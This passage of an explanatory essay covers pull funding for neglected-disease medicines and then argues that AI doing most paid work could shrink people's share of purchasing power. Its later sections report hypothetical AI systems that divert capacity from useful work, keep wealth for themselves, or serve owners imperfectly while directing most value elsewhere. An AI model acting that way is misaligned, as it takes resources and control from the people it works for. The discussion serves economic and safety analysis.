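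These figures cover the vaccine as a whole, and some children would have received it without the scheme. To estimate what the scheme added, Kremer, Levin and Snyder compared the pneumococcal vaccine with the rotavirus vaccine, which prevents a severe form of diarrhoea. Gavi bought both over roughly the same years, but only the pneumococcal vaccine had an advance market commitment. Coverage in Gavi countries caught up with the world average almost five years sooner for the pneumococcal vaccine. If it had spread as slowly as the rotavirus vaccine, they calculate, 67 million fewer infants would have received it, and more than 12 million healthy years of life would have been lost.

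If the comparison is right, the $1.5 billion fund bought those healthy years for about $125 each, not counting the base price of the extra doses. That would be a very good return. But Chen and colleagues' figures imply that the vaccine saved only about 11.6 million healthy years in all 112 countries up to 2019, fewer than Kremer, Levin and Snyder attribute to faster introduction alone. The cost per healthy year could therefore be several times higher.

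The comparison also rests on one other vaccine, and the two differed in more than how Gavi paid for them. Gavi's *Pneumococcal AMC outcomes and impact evaluation*, from 2015, found that pneumococcal vaccine coverage was three to four times that of two other vaccines at the same stage. According to the evaluation, other factors also helped, including a strong WHO recommendation that came before the scheme and a separate programme to speed up the vaccine's introduction.

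### Research or factories?

Kremer had wanted a scheme of this kind to draw companies into research on diseases such as malaria, which had no vaccine. But when donors made their pledge to the pneumococcal scheme, vaccines that covered the strains common in poor countries were already in late-stage trials. MSF's *Gavi to release funds from pneumonia vaccine subsidy* (2020) describes GSK and Pfizer as "at the brink of market entry" when the scheme began.

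Few dispute that the scheme led to hardly any research by those two companies. Gavi's own final evaluation, which drew on interviews with 71 experts, found no evidence that the scheme had sped up the development of new vaccines already in the pipeline. It did encourage companies to put several doses in one vial, which made the vaccine cheaper to produce and easier to supply in large quantities. Kremer, Levin and Snyder call the vaccine a "technologically close" target and defend the scheme mainly as a way to get enough of it made.

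The scheme is more likely to have encouraged research on the Serum Institute's vaccine. The company began work on it around 2008, after the donors announced the fund, and UNICEF reserved part of the money for later entrants. But the Gates Foundation helped pay for the research through the non-profit PATH, so push funding could explain the vaccine as well as pull funding could. The vaccine did not qualify for the scheme until the end of 2019.

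MSF's *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020) argues that the donors chose the wrong disease for a scheme meant to encourage research, because poor countries lacked the pneumococcal vaccine on account of its price. MSF also says the donors overpaid. Pfizer and GSK received 82 percent of the fund, although, according to MSF, they had earned nearly $50 billion from pneumococcal vaccines worldwide in ten years. The negotiators didn't know what the vaccine cost to make, and MSF thinks a lower price would still have attracted the companies.

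Shortages are MSF's other main complaint. The companies built enough capacity to meet their contracts, but UNICEF had based the contracts on forecasts that turned out too low in the early years. From 2012 to 2014 supply fell short by up to 29 million doses, and 23 countries had to delay introducing the vaccine. MSF estimates that 26 million children were born without access to it as a result.

Kremer, Levin and Snyder, who were all in the group of economists that helped design the scheme, reply that the price should be compared with the lowest one at which a company will take part, not with the cost of making the vaccine. That minimum may be higher than the production cost, since the company has to pay for a new factory and may fear that richer customers will demand the same discount. The donors didn't know the minimum, and offering too much would waste some money, while offering too little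 would leave children without the vaccine.

They calculate that offering $3.50 was better than offering $2 even if the lower price carried only a 4 percent risk that the companies would refuse. This assumes that donors would have spent the savings on health programmes that just met a WHO standard for good value, at a cost of one year's national income per person for each healthy year gained. Many programmes cost far less. If the savings had gone to one of those, the risk would have to be several times greater to justify the higher price, and they acknowledge that the result is sensitive to this assumption. They also concede that at least one of the companies would probably have accepted less than $3.50, since both stayed in when the price fell to $2.90.

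MSF is probably right about price, though nobody could have been sure of that in 2007. The shortages are weaker evidence against the scheme, because rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment, had worse ones. A fairer criticism is that the donors waited for competition that arrived ten years late. A Serum Institute executive had predicted that large companies would take most of the fund, with "maybe a few crumbs left for us". The fund's last $187.5 million went to Covid-19 vaccines instead.

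No donor has yet used an advance market commitment to start research on a vaccine that poor countries need but that is still far from finished. Kremer, Levin and Snyder think such a commitment could do more good than one for a nearly finished vaccine, but that it would be harder to win political support for it. Companies with an almost finished product have more reason to lobby for a commitment, and politicians prefer results that arrive while they are in office.

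Covid-19 was a partial test of pull funding. In July 2020 the US government promised Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses of a vaccine that was still in trials, payable only if regulators authorised it. Pfizer took no American money for its research and had an authorised vaccine by December. But rich countries obviously wanted a vaccine, so Pfizer would probably have tried without the promise.

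### Vouchers for faster review

A priority review voucher rewards a company with a faster FDA review. Congress created it in 2007, following a proposal by David Ridley and two colleagues at Duke University. If the FDA approves a company's drug or vaccine for an eligible tropical disease, the company gets a voucher that it can use for any other product or sell. The voucher shortens the FDA's target for reviewing that product from ten months to six.

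If a new obesity drug will earn $1 billion a year in profit until its patent expires, starting sales four months earlier adds about $333 million. The true gain is smaller, because reviews can run past their target dates and companies value money earned years later less than money now. In 2026, two vouchers earned with drugs for rare childhood diseases sold for roughly $200 million each.

A voucher is worth the same whether it rewards a drug for malaria or one for sleeping sickness, so it should help with diseases that have few patients, which sales-based schemes serve badly. A voucher worth roughly $200 million would also cover the cost of developing a new drug across most of DNDi's range of €60 million to €190 million, but not at the top.

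For a company just starting human trials, the reward is uncertain and distant. Suppose approval is seven years away and the chance of success is 22 percent, the rate DNDi assumes. Discounted at 10 percent a year, a $200 million voucher is worth only about $23 million at the start of trials. It is worth nearly the full amount to a company that already has a finished drug and needs only to file for approval in the United States.

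Several early priority review vouchers went to drugs already in use abroad. Miltefosine, a treatment for leishmaniasis, had been on sale in India since 2002. The Canadian company Knight Therapeutics won American approval for it in 2014 and sold the voucher to Gilead for $125 million. Benznidazole, an old Chagas drug, earned a voucher in 2017. That year, Congress began to require new clinical trials for a voucher. Companies still don't have to supply the drug to the countries that need it or keep the price low.

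Moxidectin, the river blindness drug, is the best evidence that vouchers can work. Its development had stalled when an investment fund backed Medicines Development for Global Health, the non-profit that registered it, expecting to be repaid through the voucher. Malan and colleagues say that vouchers helped bring both moxidectin and tafenoquine, a malaria drug from GSK, to market. Both were old compounds, so the vouchers helped finish research that others had started.

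There is little sign that vouchers started new research. A 2017 study in *JAMA* by Nina Jain and colleagues found no significant increase after 2007 in the number of new drugs and vaccines for neglected tropical diseases entering trials. In 2020 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, reached a similar conclusion from the few existing studies, although the companies it interviewed said that vouchers had influenced their decisions. Malan and colleagues also call the vouchers' success limited, but their count ends in 2011, when the FDA had awarded only one.

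Congress has also made the reward less valuable by offering it for other purposes. It extended vouchers to rare childhood diseases in 2012 and to defences against biological and other attacks in 2016. The FDA has since awarded far more for childhood diseases than for tropical ones. Each additional voucher goes to a buyer with less to gain from a faster review, which lowers the price of all vouchers. Ridley and Stéphane Régnier estimated in 2016 that a voucher would be worth more than $200 million in a year when only one was for sale and less than $100 million if there were four.

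Prices have roughly followed this pattern. One voucher sold for $350 million in 2015, when there were few. The usual price then dropped to around $100 million as more came on the market. It recovered after the childhood programme lapsed at the end of 2024, but Congress has since renewed that programme. In 2025 the FDA also introduced a separate voucher for products it considers national priorities, with a promised review time of one or two months. Companies can't sell these, but a company that receives one doesn't need to buy the older kind.

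American patients and insurers pay for the vouchers indirectly, through four more months of patented prices on whichever drug the buyer uses the voucher for, though some patients benefit from getting that drug sooner. A company that develops a cure for a Congolese disease may thus be paid out of sales of an obesity drug.

### Paying by health gained

The Health Impact Fund would reward companies according to how much their medicines improve health. Aidan Hollis, an economist at the University of Calgary, and Thomas Pogge, a philosopher at Yale, proposed it in 2008. Governments would put at least $6 billion a year into a common pool. A company could keep its patent profits, or register a new medicine with the fund and sell it everywhere at about the cost of production. For ten years, the fund would pay the company in proportion to its medicine's share of the health gained from all registered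 medicines.

In the earlier worked example, the drug for disease A gave 10 million patients a year one healthy year each, but patients could pay only $5 above production cost. If the company registers this drug, and all other registered medicines together also add 10 million healthy years annually, the fund would pay $300 for each healthy year and the drug would earn $3 billion a year. The drug for disease B adds only 20,000 healthy years, so it would earn $6 million from the fund, compared with $400 million from its insured patients, and its company would not register it.

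If a rate of $300 made registration very profitable, more companies would join, and the rate would fall because the same $6 billion would be divided among more health gains. This protects the fund's budget, but a company deciding on research wouldn't know the rate it would receive ten years later.

Even with the fund, a drug for a disease with very few patients would be a borderline investment. If a cure gives each of 600 sleeping sickness patients 30 more years of life, it adds 18,000 healthy years annually. At $300 per healthy year, the fund would pay $5.4 million a year, or $54 million over ten years, close to the €58 million that DNDi expected to spend on acoziborole. But the fund would pay only for improvement over earlier treatments, and NECT already cures about 94 percent of patients who reach a hospital. Acoziborole's reward would depend on estimates of how many patients would otherwise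 never have reached a hospital and how many future infections the drug prevents.

The main practical objection to the plan is that a medicine's effect is hard to measure. It depends on whether a nurse diagnoses the disease and whether the patient finishes the tablets. Many poor countries don't record most deaths, so assessors would have to rely on models. Estimates of the effect of pneumococcal vaccine, one of the most closely studied vaccines, differ about fourfold, and under the fund a disagreement of that size could be worth billions of dollars. Companies would therefore have good reason to dispute the models' assumptions.

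The fund also needs governments to commit $6 billion a year for decades, nearly one and a half times what the world now spends on research into neglected diseases. The commitment has to be long because a company won't begin ten years of research for a reward that a new parliament could cancel. No government has provided the money, so there are no results to judge.

### The 2026 plan for Bundibugyo

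In June 2026, three weeks after Congo declared the Bundibugyo outbreak, CEPI and Gavi announced a plan that combined push and pull funding. Gavi's *From market failure to epidemic preparedness* (2026) attributes the lack of a vaccine to unpredictable outbreaks, which leave manufacturers without steady demand or a guaranteed buyer.

CEPI is contributing more than $60 million in push funding for three types of vaccine. One uses the same altered livestock virus as Ervebo and had the best evidence from animals. The Oxford vaccine was expected to be the fastest to manufacture at scale, and the third uses messenger RNA, like Moderna's Covid vaccine. The money pays for the starting material, animal tests and first human trials. It also pays manufacturers to make doses for later trials at the same time, so those trials can start as soon as the early results look good.

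Gavi approved up to $40 million from an emergency fund to help manufacturers invest in production capacity before they know whether a vaccine will reach the market. Gavi calls this pull funding, but the term fits only if payment depends on the vaccine working. If manufacturers keep the money after a failure, Gavi bears the risk, as CEPI does.

Push-funded development has moved quickly by the usual standards, and the Oxford vaccine is already in its efficacy trial. But nobody has yet shown that any candidate protects people, so it is too early to tell whether Gavi's money has added anything.

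An earlier agreement may be a better model, because Gavi made it between epidemics. In January 2016, as the West African outbreak was ending, Gavi paid Merck $5 million towards future purchases of its unlicensed Ebola vaccine. In return, Merck agreed to seek a licence and keep 300,000 doses ready for emergencies. Those doses were available when Ebola returned to eastern Congo in 2018. Nobody made a similar agreement for Bundibugyo, for which no company had a vaccine to store.

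### What a promise of money changes

Under all these schemes, companies still choose which products to develop by comparing expected revenue with cost, the rule that caused the neglect. Donors, governments or American patients add revenue for diseases where it would otherwise be too low, and the priority each disease gets then depends on how much they add.

The pneumococcal scheme gave poor children far more weight in the market than they would otherwise have had, but still much less than rich children. Pfizer received at most $7 for each dose for a child in a Gavi country, while the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was paying $137 a dose when Kremer, Levin and Snyder wrote. Poorer countries in the Americas that didn't qualify for Gavi's price paid $12 or more. Countries lose Gavi's support as they grow richer, and MSF warns that some may then be unable to afford even the base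 price.

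## From poor patients to people with a shrinking share of wealth

Patients with neglected diseases depend on other people's money because they earn little themselves. Those with more to spend are also human, and some of them need the same medicines. If AI systems come to do most paid work, many more people could lack earnings, and some of the world's money might not belong to any human.

### The argument in four premises

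An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, such as running a warehouse or trading shares. The argument from neglected diseases to people in general goes like this:

1. Investors fund firms according to what they earn, and people will copy and keep AI agents on the same basis, whether the agents work for firms or for themselves.
2. Earnings reflect customers' wants, weighted by their purchasing power.
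3. People's share of total purchasing power will fall as AI systems do more of the work.
4. Nobody else will make up the difference.

If all four hold, then what the economy produces, and which AI agents spread, will track human needs less closely than they do now.

Nobody appears to have published this argument, so this section reconstructs it by joining research on neglected diseases to a separate debate about AI and the economy. The closest match to its conclusion is a scenario in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In it, robots become legal persons in 2030 and soon overtake people at almost all remaining paid work. Robots become the main producers and consumers, people become "a minority class of consumers", and share prices become less tied to human prosperity as robots increasingly serve other robots. The scenario is illustrative and is not evidence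 that this will happen.

The economist Daron Acemoglu (2020) wrote that rich economies have no reason to develop the labour-intensive technology that would suit India or Brazil, or seeds for tropical farms. Rethink Priorities' *What do increasing AI capabilities mean for global health and development* connects AI with neglected diseases more directly, but as a tool for discovering drugs and diagnosing patients. AI could help by making research cheaper, since a smaller market could then repay the cost.

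### Does production follow money outside medicine?

Medicines have unusually high research costs, so the link between money and products might be weaker elsewhere. Jaravel (2018) tested this link in ordinary American shopping in *The Unequal Gains from Product Innovations*, using barcode records from about 50,000 households a year between 2004 and 2015. For products that stayed on sale from one year to the next, prices rose 0.66 percentage points a year faster for the poorest fifth of households than for the richest fifth, a gap of about 7 percent over eleven years.

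Jaravel argues that firms launched more products for richer households because those households' spending was growing faster, and that the extra competition held down the prices of existing products. Organic spinach cost 60 percent more than ordinary spinach in 2004 and only 7 percent more in 2015. Cheaper organic food also lowered the official food price index, which the government uses to adjust food stamps, so poor families' benefits rose more slowly even though most of those families didn't buy organic food.

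To check that demand was the cause, Jaravel followed Acemoglu and Linn in using only the changes in demand that came from some social groups growing faster than others. When demand for a type of product grew one percentage point faster, its inflation was 0.42 points lower. He calculates that this process accounts for more than half of the inflation gap between rich and poor. He also found that the effect depended on growth in demand, so a large but stagnant market did not have it. People whose spending grew more slowly than AI systems' spending might therefore lose out on new products even before their own spending fell.

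The economist Joseph Schumpeter took the opposite view of capitalism, writing in 1942 that its achievement was to bring silk stockings within the reach of factory girls, as products made for the rich became cheap enough for everyone. Jaravel accepts that this often happens, as with cars. But many products never spread from rich to poor buyers, because the two groups buy different things. *Inflation inequality*, his later review of the subject, gives the same reason.

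The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Product innovations and inflation in the U.S. retail sector have magnified inequality* notes that the data mainly cover American shops over one period. Jaravel's gap was smaller across all household spending, at 0.37 points a year. Poor shoppers still got new products, whereas patients with sleeping sickness often got none. A new flavour of soup costs little to develop, so even modest sales can cover the cost.

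Farming is a closer match to medicine because crops also get diseases, which differ from place to place. Moscona and Sastry (2022), in *Inappropriate Technology*, matched agricultural technology to the pests and diseases that attack each crop and found that more technology is developed against those present in high-income countries. In slides on this work, Moscona (2023) reports an average of 57.2 patents for each pest or disease found in the United States and 11.1 for each one that is not. For those found in only one country, the average is 42.1 for the United States, 1.9 for India and 1.0 for Brazil.

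India has many times more farmers than the United States, so the number of people affected can't explain that gap. Money may not fully explain it either. About half of the world's private spending on agricultural research is in the United States, according to *Who Benefits from Technological Progress*, and scientists tend to study the pests around them. Indian farmers may also have been unable to buy patented seeds, or Indian courts may have been unlikely to protect the patents. Whatever the causes, Moscona and Sastry estimate in a 2025 version of their paper that technology designed for other places explains 15 to 20 percent of the differences in farm productivity between countries.

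### Design and law as rivals to revenue

Drug companies grow or shrink over decades, but a company can copy software as soon as it has a computer to run it on. Suppose two kinds of AI agent start out equally common, and their owners spend all their profits on running more copies. If one kind earns 10 percent a month above its running costs and the other earns 5 percent, the first will be about 16 times as common after five years, even if nobody prefers it.

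Revenue isn't the only thing that shapes AI systems, however. Developers choose what to train a system to do, and much of that happens before a customer pays for anything. A developer can train an agent to refuse to help with fraud even though fraud is profitable. Governments can ban some uses and license others. This objection is serious because a firm that can decide its agents' goals in detail has more control over them than a drug company has over its scientists' interests.

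Medicine is also heavily regulated, but banning dangerous drugs does little to create missing ones, and it has never made a company study sleeping sickness. Law can sometimes require unprofitable work, as when the United States made companies test medicines in children. That rule worked because the companies wanted to sell to American adults. If human customers became a small part of a company's revenue, the threat of losing them would matter less, although a government could still take the company's licence or cut off its electricity.

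Market pressure can also keep AI agents useful, though only to whoever is paying. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models AI systems that may divert some of their capacity away from useful work. In one version, more automation makes useful work more rewarding, so the systems divert less capacity and total output rises. The effect on wages is ambiguous, and workers who have no claim on dividends may not share in the gain. This result assumes a fixed amount of AI capacity, and adding more can undo the improvement.

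### Where people's income would come from

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the best-known case that people's share of purchasing power will fall, in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that the economy serves people today partly because firms need human workers. Workers spend their wages on what they want, and firms compete for that spending without any government having to organise it. If AI systems do the work more cheaply, competition pushes each firm to replace its workers, even if its managers would rather not. Workers then lose their wages, and their spending no longer guides production.

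Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people become richer but lose influence over the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land or energy. Whether relative disempowerment does any harm depends on whether people's share of wealth matters as well as its level. Kulveit and colleagues also consider AI systems that in effect own themselves, so their earnings never go to a person.

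Losing wages would not by itself reduce people's share of income. If λ is the part of all income that pays for human work, and s is the part of the rest that goes to people as owners or through taxes, then

human share = λ + s(1 − λ).

If people own all capital, they receive 100 percent of income whether labour's share, λ, is 0.6 or zero. If λ is zero and people receive only half of the income from capital, their share is 50 percent. The argument therefore depends on AI systems, or organisations that no person benefits from, coming to receive and keep income.

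In his rough notes *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI and the economy, mainly criticises Kulveit and colleagues because he doubts that people would lose their share of wealth to AI systems. If AI systems earn no wages, he argues, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If they do earn wages, people can keep copying them until the wage barely covers the cost of the computers they run on, leaving them nothing to save. If they earn more than that, governments can tax the excess at over 50 percent and give the revenue to people. He also sees no reason why competition would make AI systems owners, since a person can compete by letting an AI system earn as much as possible on that person's behalf.

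One reply on behalf of the paper was that the argument about low wages would also rule out lasting advantages for companies. Competition pushes companies' revenue towards their costs, yet some companies earn more, reinvest it and gain lasting advantages. An AI system inside a fast-growing business might do the same. This seems right as far as it goes, but a company's profits belong to its shareholders. An AI system could keep its profits only if the law allowed it or wasn't enforced.

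### Whether owners keep what they own

*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), an essay by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, compares humanity with the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital of their time and controlled politics, so they were well placed to own the factories and railways too. Yet within 100 to 200 years they had become a minor force, and in many countries this happened without a revolution.

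According to Millidge, the aristocrats' share of wealth shrank because wealth moved from land into new kinds of asset, and much of the growth went to newcomers who started with a small loan and reinvested their profits. The aristocrats could not have bought a share of everything, because nobody can invest in every new business while it is still small. Owners also know less than managers about what a business is doing, and AI managers could widen that gap. People might then keep their shares on paper but lose any real say in what the companies make.

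Millidge adds that small losses compound. If AI systems obtain 1 percent of the value that people hold in each round of investment, then keep and reinvest it, people's share of the total falls to half after 69 rounds. He thinks incumbents have historically captured less than half of new value. If people lost half of their share in each round, they would have under 1 percent after seven.

The weak point in the comparison is that the industrialists who took the aristocrats' place were also people, so humanity's share of wealth did not change. We can't use the historical rate at which new fortunes replace old ones to estimate how much wealth would go to AI systems. Millidge's model requires AI systems to already be independent enough to hold property, and he says there is little direct economic incentive to build such systems.

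Taxes could also limit the decline in people's share of wealth. If people lose 1 percent of their holdings to AI systems in each round, but governments take 2 percent of what AI systems hold and return it to people, people's share settles at two-thirds. At 9 percent, it settles at 90 percent. Moderate taxes could therefore offset a small loss, provided that governments can find the assets and have the power to tax them. One of Davidson's critics pointed out that an AI business can make consumption, employment and investment hard to tell apart, as companies do now to reduce their tax bills.

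Property rights also depend on governments. Davidson replied that they already do, and asked why income from capital would depend on the state more than wages do. He was told that someone who loses their savings today can go back to work, but a pensioner who loses their pension may starve. People with no wages to fall back on would all be in the pensioner's position.

### Could human work keep its value?

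Some economists doubt that wages would disappear. Labour has received roughly half or more of all income for most of the past two centuries, despite tractors, looms and computers. Automation made people richer, and they spent the extra money on other things, many of which needed workers. People also pay for some services because a human provides them. Chess programs have been better than any human player for years, but professional players still earn a living.

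The theoretical version of this argument is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain by specialising even if one of them does everything better. Suppose an AI system can do an hour of your work on $0.50 of computing time. If computing time is plentiful, no employer will pay you much more than $0.50 an hour, or $4 for an eight-hour day, which isn't enough to live on in most places. But if computing time is scarce, and the amount needed to do an hour of your work could earn $50 elsewhere, it is worth paying you up to $50 an hour to free it. Comparative advantage guarantees that there is useful work for you to do, but not that you can live on the pay.

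The dispute is largely about whether computing power stays scarce and whether AI leaves some necessary tasks undone. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) works through several cases. If AI fully automates only a fraction of essential tasks, its share of income rises at first and then declines towards zero, and inequality falls back towards its earlier level. In another case, AI respects people's property rights but accumulates physical capital of its own. The human and AI economies then grow side by side, and the human economy's share of output gradually vanishes as human work becomes negligible beside AI's. This is the case that fits the argument here, and it requires AI to hold capital but does not require theft or violence.

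*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper about the legal status of AI agents, describes where the gains from automation will go as a hard economic question that depends on how several markets respond. That is a fair summary of the evidence. Labour's share of income looks likely to fall if AI systems can do nearly everything cheaply, but humanity's share of all wealth would fall only if AI systems were also allowed to own things.

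### Wealth held by a few people, or by no person

Suppose AI systems do nearly all the work and own nothing. People still own all the wealth, but a small number of shareholders own most of it. Davidson thinks this is the real conclusion of the economic argument. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises another writer's reason for expecting such inequality to last. If everyone has equally good AI advice, everyone earns the same return on their investments, and nobody can catch up by working or starting a business, so someone who begins with nothing would still have nothing.

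If a few thousand very rich people held most of the wealth, they would still get cancer, and a drug that cured them would usually work on everyone else. Poor patients already benefit in a similar way from treatments, such as HIV drugs, that richer people wanted for themselves.

If AI systems or organisations without human beneficiaries held the wealth, the wealthy would no longer share most of people's needs, since software doesn't catch malaria. Their purchases might make electricity or computing cheaper for people, and people might be able to use discoveries these buyers funded for other purposes, as happened with ivermectin. But these buyers wouldn't want vaccines for their own use. For drug companies, every human disease would become more like the Type III diseases that only poor countries have.

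A company could reach this position through a series of ordinary legal decisions. *Consider granting AIs freedom* describes a proposal to give AI agents a peaceful place in the legal system by granting those that ask for autonomy many of the rights of human adults, including self-ownership and the right to make contracts. *How to Count AIs* instead discusses companies that AI systems run but people own, so an owner who dislikes how the AI system uses the company's money has a reason to object.

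Counting sales to AI agents could overstate how much weight people had lost in markets. If a grocery company's AI agent buys electricity for its delivery vans, the power company has an AI customer, but the money still comes from people who want groceries. AI agents could make 90 percent of all purchases while people controlled all the final spending. People's weight would begin to fall when AI systems could spend on goals of their own, or when agents meant to serve people kept most of the proceeds. Davidson describes the second possibility in a story where competition forces people to use highly capable but imperfectly loyal AI systems, which direct more than 99 percent of the value they create to ends other than their owners'.

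### Who would make up the difference?

Donors have paid for some research on neglected diseases, but their record gives two reasons to doubt that charity would make up a large shortfall. First, donors have been selective. Project Syndicate's *The Forgotten Sick* attributes the focus on AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria to advocates' influence and to the fear that these diseases might threaten rich countries. Second, donors have underfunded the research even though it costs little relative to world output. Research spending on neglected diseases in 2023 was $4.17 billion, about 0.004 percent of world output, yet tuberculosis research got less than a fifth of the amount governments had agreed on. Aid budgets have since been cut.

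Davidson argues, probably correctly, that the owners of an AI-run economy could keep today's population alive very cheaply. One reply was that an owner might always find a use for the money that seems better, such as preserving a simulation of humanity's greatest moments instead of its living members. That example is far-fetched, but donors have passed over cheap opportunities to help for much more ordinary reasons.

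Citizens of democracies who lose their jobs to AI have an advantage that neglected patients lacked, because they can vote for people who promise to tax its proceeds. A Congolese farmer could not vote in the American, British or Italian elections that decided how much aid there would be, or punish a government that reduced it. *How to Count AIs* relies on this advantage when it notes that humans will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. Millidge also expects political power to outlast economic power, and points to the growth of welfare states.

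The vote may not keep its present value, though. Governments have paid for their citizens' health partly because they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers. The American army paid for research on malaria drugs in the 1960s because its troops were falling ill. A government that gets its revenue from AI companies and its security from machines has less to lose by neglecting its people. Davidson accepts that this could concentrate power in a small group of officials, executives and owners, and disagrees only with the claim that this group would lose control too. Kulveit and colleagues think the losses would reinforce one another, as wealthier AI-run organisations gained influence over laws and culture.

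Voting also protects only people who can vote in the countries where the wealth is taxed. If most AI companies pay their taxes in the United States and China, an American who loses a job may get a cheque from the government, while a farmer in Congo still depends on foreigners' generosity. The people who are neglected now would therefore benefit least from voting.

The other difference is that people collectively still own nearly all of the world's wealth and can attach conditions to it before any of it changes hands. They can also write the rules about who may own property and what taxes owners owe. Neglected patients never had the wealth, so they could only ask for it, and their best hope was that someone would make a promise and keep it.

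### Transfers, shared ownership and reserved purchases

Taxing AI companies and paying the money to citizens would work much like aid. It would restore some purchasing power and let people decide what to buy. It would also share aid's main weakness, because each new government could reduce the payments. Kulveit and colleagues worry that relying on such transfers shifts the burden of protecting people onto the state just when the state needs them less. *How to Count AIs* suggests concentrating the money on people who lose their jobs to automation, which would be cheaper but would leave out people who never had a job.

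Davidson proposes a way to make the payments harder to cancel. A government would use taxes on AI to give everyone some capital, require them by law to invest it, and let them spend only the interest. Their income would then not depend on a yearly vote. Devpolicy Blog proposed a similar endowment for neglected disease research. Shared ownership is also loosely comparable to push funding, since both put money in place before anyone knows what it will produce, and both can give the holders a say in what gets made.

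The world's private wealth is roughly $500 trillion. If a twentieth of it were divided into equal accounts for 8.2 billion people, each account would hold about $3,000 and, at a 4 percent return, pay about $120 a year. That would be a noticeable sum in rural Congo but a trivial one in Ohio. If AI made capital far more productive, the payments would grow too, as long as the accounts held the assets that were growing.

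Defenders of Kulveit and colleagues pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada then had no legal way to buy shares in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, three leading AI developers that were still private. Others replied that such rules would keep AI systems from investing too, so the gains would go to the few people allowed to invest. A government could avoid the problem by taking its tax in shares, which would give every account a stake in the new companies.

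Spreading one kind of asset more evenly can even make access to scarce goods less equal. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, models an economy in which automation makes some goods cheap while others, such as land, stay in fixed supply. Once people have enough of the cheap goods, each person's access to the scarce ones depends on a weighted average of their share of purchasing power and their share of scarce assets. Suppose the two shares count equally, and one group has 70 percent of the purchasing power and 30 percent of the land, while another has the reverse. Each group gets half of the scarce goods. If a reformer then divides the land equally and changes nothing else, the first group gets 60 percent and the second gets 40.

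Reserved purchases would work like an advance market commitment. One or more governments would promise to spend a fixed share of their revenue on goods that meet a specification based on people's needs, such as a vaccine or housing at a certain price. AI agents and firms that served those needs would then earn money and expand. But suppliers might have better offers. If AI-run businesses were bidding for the same engineers, factories and electricity, a fund that covered the cost of a new drug today might not cover it in ten years. The promise would have to grow with the economy, and somebody would have to revise the specification without letting the suppliers write it.

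Millidge's own remedy, which has no equivalent in the history of neglected diseases, is to prevent the creation of AI systems that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves financially without human oversight. Kulveit and colleagues also list limits on AI systems' ownership of assets as a possible measure. Nobody could have helped sleeping sickness patients by abolishing the demand for cancer drugs, because cancer patients had needs of their own. The proposal to grant AI systems freedom is partly about whether they could have interests that deserve the same respect. If they could, a ban would do moral as well as economic harm.

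All of these measures are easier to adopt while people hold most of the wealth, and all of them require later governments to honour them. English landowners tried something similar with family settlements that stopped heirs from selling the estate, sometimes for generations. The settlements kept many estates together, but they also kept the families' money in farmland while American grain was driving down its value, until Parliament gave the heirs the power to sell in 1882.

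## Does a smaller share matter if the total grows?

Sleeping sickness patients have very little money and a tiny share of the world's purchasing power, so their history alone can't show which matters. In an AI economy, people's share could shrink while the amount of money they have grows.

Kulveit and colleagues use "relative disempowerment" for the case where people's share of the economy falls while their living standards hold steady or rise. Almost all economic activity then goes into building computing infrastructure and running calculations that no person has a use for. The researchers consider this an enormous loss because people would no longer decide how most resources are used. In absolute disempowerment, living standards fall too. AI-run businesses outbid people, and suppliers may stop making resource-intensive goods or neglect their supply chains because other customers are more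 profitable. Entertainment could still be very cheap because computing would be plentiful.

Whether relative disempowerment turns into the absolute kind depends on what happens to prices.

### A hundredfold economy

Suppose output grows from 100 to 10,000, measured in constant prices, while people's share of it falls from 60 percent to 3 percent. AI systems, or organisations with no human beneficiaries, hold the rest. People's purchasing power then rises from 60 to 300. (People own nearly everything today, so 60 percent is a low place to start. Starting from 100 percent, their purchasing power would triple.)

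On average, people can buy five times as much as before, but some goods will get more expensive relative to the average and others cheaper. If people spend the same fraction of their money on a good as before, the amount they can buy is multiplied by five, then divided by the factor by which its relative price has changed.

| Price of the good | Amount people can buy |
|---|---|
| Halves | 10 times as much |
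| Stays the same | 5 times as much |
| Rises 5-fold | The same |
| Rises 20-fold | A quarter |
| Rises 100-fold | A twentieth |

In the last row, the price has risen as fast as the economy has grown, and people's consumption has fallen from 60 to 3, in the same proportion as their share.

A new medicine has a fixed research cost, so its development depends on whether total sales can cover that cost. In the earlier worked example, the patients with disease A could raise $500 million towards research that cost $1 billion. With five times the money they could raise $2.5 billion, and the research would go ahead. Diseases that already have drugs would get more of them. At elasticities between 0.2 and 1, the range that seemed reasonable for medicines, a fivefold market would bring about 1.4 to 5 times as many new drugs.

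But research could also become more expensive. If AI-run businesses wanted the same engineers, laboratories and electricity, and bid up their price a hundredfold, research on A's drug would cost $100 billion. A's patients would lose their drug once the cost had risen more than two and a half times. A hundredfold rise in the price of every input seems unlikely, since the AI systems that made the economy grow could do much of the research themselves. It would be harder to find more trial volunteers, and they might want more money for their time because their incomes would have risen fivefold.

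Land behaves differently because nobody can make much more of it. If all buyers spend the same fraction of their money on land, each gets land in proportion to that money, and people's portion falls from 60 percent to 3 percent. More generally,

people's portion = h ÷ (h + r(1 − h)),

where h is people's share of purchasing power, and r is the fraction of their money that other buyers spend on land, relative to the fraction that people spend. If r is one tenth, people's portion falls from 94 percent to 24 percent. If r is zero, people keep all the land however small their share. The formula treats land as something everybody rents afresh each year. Anyone who already owned land would grow rich as its price rose, and the tenants would bear the loss.

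The owners of AI systems will also want some of the same things as other people. If they pay for the design of a better battery, others can use the design at little extra cost, a spillover like the one that brought HIV drugs to Africa. But two buyers can't use the same battery at once. Similarly, a data centre whose owners pay for a better type of power station may still raise its neighbours' electricity bills until somebody builds enough of those stations.

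### Outbid for rice

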